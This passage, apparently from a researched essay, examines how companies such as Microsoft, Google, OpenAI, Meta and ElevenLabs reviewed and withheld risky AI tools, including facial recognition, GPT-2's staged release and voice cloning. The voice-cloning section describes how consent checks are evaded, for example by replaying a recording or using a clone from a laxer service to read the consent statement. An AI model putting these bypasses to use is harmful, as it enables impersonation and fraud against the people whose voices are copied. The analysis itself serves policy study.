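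VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, which carries a Reuters report of the speech, also describes a refusal based more directly on the risk of misuse. Microsoft declined to put facial recognition on cameras throughout the capital of a country that the American non-profit Freedom House had rated "not free". Smith said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. More accurate software would have at least partly removed the objection to the Californian project, but it would have strengthened the objection to this one, because a government that wants to find out who attended a demonstration benefits from every correct match. Vetting would not have helped either, since the customer was the one feared to misuse the system.

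Microsoft did accept an American prison as a customer, on the grounds that the setting was limited and the system would make the prison safer. Microsoft's training course gives a more detailed account of what may be the same episode as the Californian one. A law enforcement agency asked for facial recognition at traffic stops, at prison check-in and for prisoners moving around the building. The Sensitive Uses group judged each use separately, which let it refuse to support the traffic stops while allowing a trial of the prison uses. The trial was allowed on the condition that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before extending the system to anything else.

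A committee that judges one customer at a time cannot stop that customer from going to a competitor, and Smith warned in 2019 of a "race to the bottom" without regulation. Within a single week in June 2020, three large suppliers of facial recognition went beyond judging individual customers and restricted sales more broadly. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) reports that IBM would stop selling the technology for the foreseeable future and Amazon would keep it from police for a year. Microsoft, which had declined to rule out sales to police eighteen months earlier, would not sell it to American police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights.

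### Models kept back because of misuse

After several reviews of text-to-speech software, Google's executive council decided not to release the models as open source, because people could put them to "nefarious use". Google still offered text-to-speech as a cloud service, so it kept controls it would have lost by publishing the weights. Honest customers gave up relatively little. Microsoft's panel reached a comparable compromise over Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a particular person's voice.

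The second case began in early 2020 with a study of deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of real people. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, found five kinds of attack that could fool a leading deepfake detector. A Google researcher asked for a review before publishing because the paper could help forgers evade detection, though it could also help developers fix their detectors. The reviewers approved the paper but withheld the model the researchers had used. A skilled forger could still learn from the paper, but would have to do more of the work.

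Neither decision set a release date or a test that the model could later pass, whereas the credit policy stated what would have to change.

### What gives a committee force

These five committees were internal, so they could hardly bind their companies legally. Schuett and colleagues note that even an outside board with a contract can at most make the company liable for breaking it. Informally, a board can publish its decision and let the public react, or its members can resign. A company that depends on scarce engineers may also give way if enough of them threaten to leave.

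Google's committees had authority because management delegated it to them. Leaders approved the changes that reviewers and developers agreed on, and the changes became part of the product's development plan. A committee's power also depends on its voting rules and on what happens when members disagree. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that requires too large a majority may be unable to adopt some decisions. If a deal needs unanimous support to proceed, one doubtful member can block it. Google Cloud escalated cases "as needed", so a doubtful member of its deal committee may only have been able to refer the deal to more senior people.

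The most expert members of a review committee may not be the most senior. Senior members find it easier to gain trust, get information and influence decisions, but companies have trouble recruiting them, and junior staff often do the work. IBM filled its board with heads of department, who could presumably make their departments comply but also had their own business to protect. Microsoft's panel had more specialists but less authority, and referred its hardest cases to more senior people.

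A board also needs money, time and information. Meta's Oversight Board has an annual budget of $20 million. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of the two official meetings held annually. Members who meet twice a year depend heavily on what management tells them, and Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can hide an important fact in a long document.

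Schuett and colleagues suggest protecting a board's independence by letting it choose its own new members, preventing the company from removing members over unwelcome decisions, and funding it indirectly, as Meta does by paying into a trust several years in advance. Outside boards can fail without such protection or with poorly chosen members, as happened at Google and Axon. Google announced an eight-member external council in 2019, and employees petitioned against two of the appointments. About a week later, Google ended the council, saying in an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that it could not work as intended. At Axon, nine of the eleven board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

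### Whether insiders can be independent

Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make decisions with such broad consequences on their own. They argued that an internal ethics committee cannot be truly independent, and that competition limits how much it can tell the public. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought that transparent and independent company committees might be the best solution, but considered them unrealistic and preferred external oversight.

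The companies replied that they would welcome clear regulation, which they compared to safety rules for cars, as long as it was flexible enough to keep up with new technology. They added that acting responsibly was in their own financial interest. By welcoming regulation, they conceded much of the objection, since a company that could be trusted to police itself would have less need of outside rules. The financial argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Google could lose customers over a scandal about biased loans, but a company may lose little from a harm that nobody traces back to it. But Bill Foster, an American congressman, said that when legislators ask a company to give up profits for a social goal, it asks about its shareholders and competitors. He wanted laws that would bind all suppliers equally.

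The refusals are some evidence in the companies' favour. Google Cloud gave up a foothold in what it expected to be a large market, and no law obviously required it to. But the public knows about these cases mainly because company officials chose to describe them. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* likewise relied on Microsoft's statement that it had declined to build some applications. The published totals are inconclusive because they count reviews, which can end in approval. A list of cases in which executives launched a product against the reviewers' advice would be more useful evidence.

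Commercial pressure also changes over time. In 2021, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council ruled that the company could cautiously continue research on large language models but should not launch one without a full review. Schuett and colleagues note that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google spoke of "recalibrating" the level of risk it would accept.

### The committees after 2021

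Google's Responsible Innovation team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard, the company's competitor to ChatGPT, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which quotes a report in the magazine *Wired*. Gennai, the team's leader, suddenly left her post in January 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Google moved 90 per cent of the team to its trust and safety group, and some employees doubted that the company would keep its commitments.

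Google defended the changes that April in *Building for our AI future*. It said it was investing more in testing within the trust and safety group and moving other responsible AI staff from its research division to Google DeepMind, closer to the people who build the models. The move could make their advice more timely, but it also puts them nearer to the pressure to launch. By 2026, Google was describing a four-phase process that runs from early research to monitoring after launch. It is less clear what happened to Lemonaid, Iced Tea and the executive council.

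Microsoft kept and expanded its panel. In 2019 the company moved the programme from the Aether Committee to a new Office of Responsible AI, and Aether went back to giving advice. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists team members with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, international relations, social science and law, among other fields. Experts from elsewhere in the company join them for difficult cases. The team largely advises product developers, and its reviews produce requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules.

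The team still reviews cases involving both misuse and other harms. In 2024 it reviewed a spoken version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and had red teams look for ways to misuse it. To stop the assistant from mimicking real people, the developers added a check that blocks any output that differs too much from its available voices. The team also reviewed software that drafts summaries for radiologists. Because the software could mistakenly produce a summary that did not match the doctor's findings, Microsoft required a radiologist to approve each one.

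According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. The recent total works out at eight or nine a week and is roughly twice the earlier yearly average. At that rate, few submissions can receive the two years of debate that the panel gave to Custom Neural Voice. More than 30 per cent of the recent cases involved AI agents or other partly autonomous systems. Smith, who helped to found Aether, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, now lead a council of executives that reviews the company's whole responsible AI programme every quarter. The programme's leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board of directors.

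## GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

The public learned only afterwards that Google had withheld its speech models. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced in the same post both a new language model and its decision to withhold it.

GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

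OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the trained model, the training data and the training code. It published a paper and a much smaller version for researchers to experiment with.

OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The more definite phrase "too dangerous to release" appeared in headlines for articles such as the World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (2019), but not in OpenAI's post.

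The post's seven authors included policy director Jack Clark and policy researcher Miles Brundage. Neither the post nor OpenAI's later report on the experiment describes a review committee or names the person who made the final decision.

### Four releases in nine months

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the weights a model learns in training.

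| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector and an updated report |

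The model sizes come from the updated report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's earlier posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller models. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) on the day of the last release, just under nine months after the announcement.

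In May OpenAI reasoned that the 355-million-parameter model carried much less risk than the largest one, and that many other groups could already train a similar model. This was an argument about marginal risk, though OpenAI did not quantify that risk.

OpenAI also began sharing the two largest models with outside researchers. Of its four partners, Cornell University studied readers, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied extremist propaganda, the University of Texas at Austin studied detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias. Under the standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research and had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

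### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain tested how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, a person selected the model's better stories, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

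Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up that autumn without the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a news report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

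The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Only the improvement over the 355-million-parameter model was statistically significant. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but no reader indicated that they thought a machine had written the text.

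One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model was that it differed little from the second-largest, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million model, more than four times the difference OpenAI cited. Using a fixed baseline would have revealed this larger difference. The survey was also narrow, since it used one news event and measured whether people believed a story, not whether it changed their opinions.

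Detectors were likely to work less well on a real website than in the laboratory. OpenAI's first, simple detector identified text from the smallest model with 88 per cent accuracy and text from the largest with 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The detector it published in November reached about 95 per cent on the largest model. An attacker could lower these figures by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a narrower set of texts). When OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a detector built for the original model fell to 76 per cent.

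OpenAI thought a website would need a machine-text detector that was at least 99.9 per cent accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by machines, and that its detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected websites to keep relying on other signals, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

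To test whether extremists could adapt GPT-2, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned it on four collections of writing: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist magazines and books, and Marxist-Leninist works. They then asked each version to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, and fed the last sentence of each answer back in to get a longer text. They analyzed keywords and topics and found that each version had picked up the vocabulary and concerns of its sources, though with lapses. The white supremacist version once called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had described that view in order to attack it.

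An existing detector missed most of the text generated by fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. The researchers pointed out that if such a detector flagged even one or two per cent of posts, that would be grounds for suspecting a network of accounts. They had not yet tested whether readers found the propaganda convincing. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, they had shown that this misuse was plausible but had not established its performance.

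OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by watching online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It divided likely attackers into three groups: unskilled people with few resources, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no clear case of misuse. The people discussing it seemed to know little about the technology, and interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could hardly observe the best-funded groups, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

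### Replication

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published a comparable model that month, partly to show it could be done. The chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

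These cases show that one laboratory can delay a model's public availability only briefly when its method is public and others can afford the computing. A model stays out of public hands only as long as every group that has it withholds it. If five groups can rebuild a model and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do so is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. With ten groups, it is about 11 per cent. For GPT-2, the delay was about six months.

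OpenAI had expected others to replicate GPT-2. By November, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI accepted that withholding the full model could no longer stop a determined attacker. It wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### Publicity, secrecy and practice

Many academics objected within days. Their complaints, as Howard (2019) summarized them in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, were that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Packt Hub reported that the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company on Twitter of spreading fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, which had good work to show, could make it look more important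 by withholding it, and could talk about saving the world.

The critics had a point about the method, since OpenAI itself described GPT-2 as a direct enlargement of its earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. But the writing in GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked a former OpenAI intern, who recalled in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) searching a model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence.

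It is harder to tell whether OpenAI wanted publicity. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that the company gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Journalists could therefore try something that most researchers could not, which supported the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity. But OpenAI also spent months on tests, some of which reflected poorly on its own detectors, and then released the full model for free. None of this reveals its motives, since a company can be worried about misuse and also enjoy the attention. Whatever the motive, the attention had a drawback, because Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk of misuse on forums to the media coverage.

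The complaint that outsiders could not properly check OpenAI's claims was largely right for the first three months, when they had only the smallest model, a paper and samples that OpenAI had chosen. It weakened in May, when the company published a large set of unselected outputs and brought in partners, though OpenAI chose the partners and could delay their papers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something embarrassing. Replication also answered part of the complaint, but only for groups that could pay for the computing. Solaiman and colleagues themselves worried that private sharing would disadvantage poorer laboratories.

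Critics also thought the danger was exaggerated. The lack of observed misuse supports them somewhat, but for most of the period the public did not have the model that OpenAI was worried about. The weeks after the Brown release are better evidence, because a comparable model was freely available and OpenAI still saw no clear misuse. However, about ten weeks is a short time to build a criminal business, and the monitoring missed the most capable attackers.

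Defenders of the decision cared less about GPT-2 than about its successors. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that considering a model's misuse before releasing it was the only sustainable way for the field to progress. On this view, OpenAI was practising a norm before anyone badly needed it, and could do so at little risk with a model that turned out to be harmless. The engineer Chip Huyen thought in 2019 that staged release did little good for work that others could easily copy, but might set a useful precedent.

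Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their news-writing model GROVER in stages, and the software company Hugging Face withheld some of its models. Leahy's change of mind suggests that discussion can influence even someone who has already copied the model. But the norm was voluntary, as the Brown release shows.

Releasing models in stages by size did not spread far, though the practice of examining misuse before a launch survived better. OpenAI made GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, available through its own servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, and that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, most of the industry came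 to test models, add safeguards and release them, and seldom withheld anything.

### Later judgements

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the staged release of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". The company attributed this to its earlier belief that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at all mental tasks, would arrive in one sudden leap. By then it expected gradual progress, so it preferred to release systems and learn from their use.

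Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, rejected this account. He said on X that no part of the GPT-2 decision had depended on expecting a leap, and that releasing the model in steps had anticipated OpenAI's current approach. The 2019 documents mostly support him. OpenAI justified the decision in them by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam, which gradual improvement in text generators could bring. The documents support him less on the step-by-step plan, which OpenAI announced only in May. Brundage worried more that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to delay a release.

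Commentators in 2026 generally agree that GPT-2 did little harm but disagree about what lesson to draw. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the model harmless but the original concern "highly reasonable", because OpenAI did not know what it had. A year earlier, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he had argued that it would be dangerous to remember only that the company looked silly, without working out why the decision was a mistake. The Decoder contrasted GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had concrete evidence of danger.

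The accusation that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity has also lasted. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), the researcher John Thickstun recalled being annoyed by the announcement because he could learn little from it without the model. He argued from the episode that investors hear a warning about a model's danger as a boast about its power. A real drawback of practising staged release on a weak model is that some of the people who watched OpenAI hold back GPT-2 became harder to convince the next time a company warned of danger.

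## Voice cloning: four companies and four decisions

A voice-cloning tool uses a recording of someone speaking to make speech that sounds like that person reading a given text. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up ElevenLabs each had such a tool ready between 2021 and 2024, and each made a different decision about releasing it. An attacker turned away by one company could soon go to another, so the four cases are a fair test of whether withholding a tool reduces harm.

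| Company and tool | Recording needed | First decision | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Custom Neural Voice | A short sample | February 2021: sale to approved customers | Same limits in 2026 |
| Meta, Voicebox | 2 seconds | June 2023: a paper and samples, but no model or code | No release |
| OpenAI, Voice Engine | 15 seconds | March 2024: a preview for a few partners | Never open to the public; approved customers can buy a similar service |
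| ElevenLabs, voice cloning | About a minute | January 2023: open to anyone who signed up | On sale; in March 2025 a ticked box was enough as proof of consent |

### Attackers and benefits

Sony AI's *Not My Voice!* (2024) identifies five recurring patterns in 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023. People cloned actors' voices, defrauded consumers, faked speech by politicians, and made dead children seem to describe their own deaths. They also used synthetic voices for swatting, making false emergency calls to send armed police to a school or home.

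The companies were less specific. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that the company had to balance restoring speech to people with impairments against risks such as political deepfakes. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) mentions "misuse and unintended harm" without saying who might cause them. OpenAI was thinking of elections. Two months before its announcement, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received a recorded call in a fake version of President Biden's voice.

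OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) also urged banks to stop identifying customers by voice, so the company was presumably concerned about theft too. According to Biometric Update's *Meta declines to make voice tool public*, an Australian journalist had already used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at the welfare agency Centrelink, and a British researcher had done the same with a bank account. Both tests showed that the attack was plausible, but they are weak evidence of how often a thief would succeed with a stranger's voice and without the account holder's other details.

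OpenAI had the best evidence of benefits, because its partners had been trying the tool since late 2023. Doctors at a health system in Rhode Island used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. Other partners translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice, gave non-verbal people a voice that did not sound robotic, and used Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya, to coach health workers. Meta described similar uses, but as future possibilities.

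ElevenLabs said it had developed its tool to dub films, audiobooks and games into other languages. It seems to have published no analysis of misuse before launch.

### What each company released

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel debated Custom Neural Voice for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. It then approved a full release, mainly on the conditions that Microsoft verify the speaker's consent and that a team with staff trained in its AI policies approve each purchase. Crampton had mentioned impaired speakers, but Technology Record's *Microsoft makes Custom Neural Voice available on Azure* named customers such as Progressive and Duolingo. Progressive, an insurer, gave its chatbot the voice of Flo, the character in its advertisements. Duolingo created a cast of characters for its language lessons.

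Meta published the method behind its Voicebox model but did not release the model. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues explain that they hid a stretch of a recording and trained the model to predict it from the transcript and the sound on either side. To clone a voice, the user supplies a few seconds of someone's speech followed by a long gap, with a transcript for both, and the model fills the gap in the same voice. In one test, listeners rated how closely a clip matched a sample of the speaker's voice, on a scale from 1 to 5. Genuine recordings of the same speaker scored 4.01, Voicebox scored 3.71, and an older system scored 3.19.

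The paper gives the training data, the settings and the size of the main model, which has 330 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the full GPT-2. A capable group could probably have rebuilt it. Speechify started a public project to reproduce it, *Meta-Voicebox* (2023), on the day of Meta's announcement. The last changes came three days later, when the training script and all the main functions were still on the to-do list. Le and colleagues also built a detector for Voicebox's output. The detector would be useful if the model leaked, but it would not necessarily recognise speech from other models.

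OpenAI let the public hear Voice Engine's speech but not use the model to copy new voices. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company developed the model in late 2022, used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023, and offered developers six ready-made voices that November. Professional actors had recorded the samples for those six. Partners who were allowed to copy new voices had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not build products in which individual users made their own voices. OpenAI monitored use and marked the audio with a hidden signal, or watermark, so that it could trace a clip to its source.

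ElevenLabs released a public test version in January 2023 that at first let anonymous users clone voices for free. The news site Vice reported that within weeks, members of the message board 4chan were posting clips in which a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) describes a doctored video, with hundreds of thousands of views, in which President Biden seemed to attack transgender people.

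ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and considered three remedies: asking for payment details, checking identity documents, or reviewing every cloning request by hand. It chose the first, which was also the cheapest. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reports that the company stopped free users from creating custom voices, promised a tool to detect AI-generated audio, and said it would ban accounts that others reported for harmful content. Requiring a payment card deters casual misuse and leaves a record of the customer, but it does not show that the person whose voice the customer uploads has agreed to the cloning.

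The OECD's incident record *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023) describes how the voice actor Allegra Clark found a clone of her voice in a sexual scene and did not get a satisfactory response from ElevenLabs. In January 2024, after voters had received a call with fake audio of Biden, the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop concluded that the audio came from ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs traced the user and suspended the account, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

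### How consent verification works

Most companies that sell voice cloning now rely on some proof that the speaker has agreed. In a strict version, the customer first applies for access. Microsoft accepts only organisations that already work with one of its account teams, and approves each use separately. The speaker then records a fixed statement. OpenAI supplies the statement in 16 languages, and the attempt fails if the speaker changes the wording. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice".

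Next the customer uploads the sample for the tool to copy. Software converts the two recordings to sets of numbers that describe the speaker's voice and measures how close the sets are. The company creates the clone if they are close enough and refuses otherwise. Microsoft keeps the recorded statement and the finished voice model so that it can examine them if someone later complains.

The method works because a typical fraudster can easily find a video of someone's grandson talking about football, but is unlikely to find one in which the grandson consents to a synthetic copy of his voice.

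In March 2025, Consumer Reports concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami identified the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only required customers to tick a box saying that they had permission. Resemble AI required customers to record the sample live, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was hard to fake except with a clone from another service.

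An attacker could clone a voice at a company that only requires users to tick a consent box, have the clone read the consent statement, and submit the recording to a stricter company. The stricter company's check would stop this only if it could tell live speech from synthetic speech. However, an attacker who already has a good clone may not need a second one.

Comparing voices introduces its own errors. If the software accepts loose matches, a brother or a good impressionist may pass, but if it requires close ones, it will reject honest customers who have a cold. Microsoft "reserves the right" to run the comparison, so it is unclear whether the company does so every time.

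Some companies verify the speaker's consent only for their better product. *Alania-2*, a November 2026 paper on a Turkish system, describes requiring a live reading and a voice match for "professional" clones, but only a declaration of consent for "instant" ones. The developers admit that nothing else prevents misuse of the instant ones. An instant clone may be good enough for a scammer to impersonate a frightened daughter on a short call over a bad line.

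A speaker who genuinely consents to one use of a recording may later discover another. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a classification of harms drawn from real incidents, includes audiobook narrators and game actors among those whose recordings companies reused for AI without clear consent. Microsoft partly addresses this problem by approving each use, provided that customers keep to what it approved.

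Requiring a spoken statement also conflicts with the benefit that three of the four companies cite, because a patient who has lost her speech cannot read the sentence aloud. The requirement also rules out cloning the voice of someone who has died. The doctors in Rhode Island could use an old video because they were trusted partners who could vouch for their patient. A company that applied the spoken check without exceptions would exclude her, while a thief with a good clone might pass. The check also does not protect against swatting, because the caller does not need to sound like any particular person.

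### Where the products stand in 2026

Microsoft has kept its limits on Custom Neural Voice even as the technology has become much easier to use. Its newest cloning model needs only 5 to 60 seconds of audio, but Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) still requires customers to go through the same access review and provide a recorded statement from the speaker. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), the notice announcing the addition of custom voices to its call-centre software in August, again made consent and approval conditions of use.

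Microsoft still required customers to apply for Custom Neural Voice when it released another speech model that anyone could download for free. The research project's public page, *VibeVoice* (2025), records that Microsoft published the model on 25 August 2025 and that it could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later Microsoft removed the code because it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Other people had already made copies, and the page still links to the weights of one version. Microsoft's notice does not describe the misuse or mention any review before the release.

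OpenAI never opened Voice Engine to the public. TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) reported that it was still in limited preview in March 2025. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, a service that copies a speaker's voice from a short recording. OpenAI sells it only to "eligible customers", who must contact its sales staff. As of October 2026, each customer could create at most 20 voices from recordings. Custom Voices runs on newer models, so it appears to be a replacement for Voice Engine rather than a release of it.

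This wider access therefore came about 21 months after the preview and three years after OpenAI first built the technology. In 2024 OpenAI had said that any broad launch should include a check that the speaker knew about the copy and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. Its current guide describes the check but does not mention the list. OpenAI has also given all developers access to a related tool that creates a voice from a written description. The tool's rules forbid asking for a named person's voice.

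Meta's announcement of Voicebox had not changed by August 2026, and the company has apparently never published the model. By then, the kind of tool Meta was withholding had become an ordinary product. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, clones a voice from a clip of up to 120 seconds.

### Withholding when a rival sells the same thing

The case against withholding a voice-cloning tool is that attackers can use a different one. In February 2023, four months before Meta announced Voicebox, Lajka, a reporter for the Associated Press, described free software that could do what ElevenLabs' tool did. The news agency used one such program to imitate two film actors within minutes. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine a year later, several start-ups already sold voice cloning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). A commentator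 for GZERO Media added that OpenAI did not need a limited test to learn the risks, since criminals had already imitated Biden and the children of frightened parents.

As in the example of the photo tool, a release adds less harm once a rival sells something similar, and a consent check reduces the added harm further. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 phone scammers succeed with a rival's tool and 6 per cent with a new, slightly better one. Releasing the new tool without safeguards adds 100 successful scams. Releasing it with a consent check that stops 80 per cent of the scammers from using it adds 20. Withholding the tool therefore prevents only 20 more scams than selling it with the check.

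This reasoning holds only if the rival's tool is equally easy to get. Custom Neural Voice had been on sale for almost two years when the 4chan clips appeared, but Microsoft would not have approved applications from the people who made them. The wave of clips came when people could use a good tool for free and anonymously. A rival's tool does little to weaken the case for withholding if access to it is strictly controlled.

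The argument also assumes a fixed number of attackers, although a new tool can attract more. Many of the people who posted the celebrity clips had probably never tried to fake a voice before, and a launch inside ChatGPT would have reached far more people than any start-up could. VibeVoice provides slight evidence of this effect, since Microsoft found misuse within eleven days even though many alternatives already existed. But nobody knows how many of those users would otherwise have used another tool.

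If attackers can turn to a rival, honest customers can too. A film studio that OpenAI turned away in 2024 could buy dubbing from ElevenLabs, so the public lost less from OpenAI's caution. People who needed help from a doctor or a specialist device had fewer alternatives, and some of them got access through the partners.

Fraud statistics could help settle the matter, and some are now available for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the bureau's complaint centre received 22,364 AI-linked complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses reported to it. Fake investments accounted for $632 million. "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, or about 0.6 per cent of the AI-linked total. Businesses lost another $30 million to AI-assisted emails from a supposed manager or supplier,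 which criminals sometimes follow up with a call in a cloned voice.

These are minimum figures. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, analysts counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI, and someone who believes he spoke to his daughter will not mention it. Fake investment schemes also use cloned celebrity voices, so part of the $632 million involved voice cloning. The figures leave out harm without a financial loss, such as what happened to Clark.

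Even a complete count would not show whether Meta's or OpenAI's restraint prevented any fraud. The bureau began to track AI separately only in 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare, and its totals do not show which company's tool was used. Pindrop could link the Biden call to ElevenLabs because it had the audio, but few fraud victims record their calls.

On the available evidence, Meta and OpenAI probably prevented little fraud by refusing a general release after early 2023, when attackers could already use ElevenLabs or free software. Microsoft's two years of debate came before those tools existed and may have achieved more, though nobody measured the effect. Its later policy looks better than either unrestricted release or complete refusal, because it let customers use the technology but refused anonymous users with a clip from the internet.

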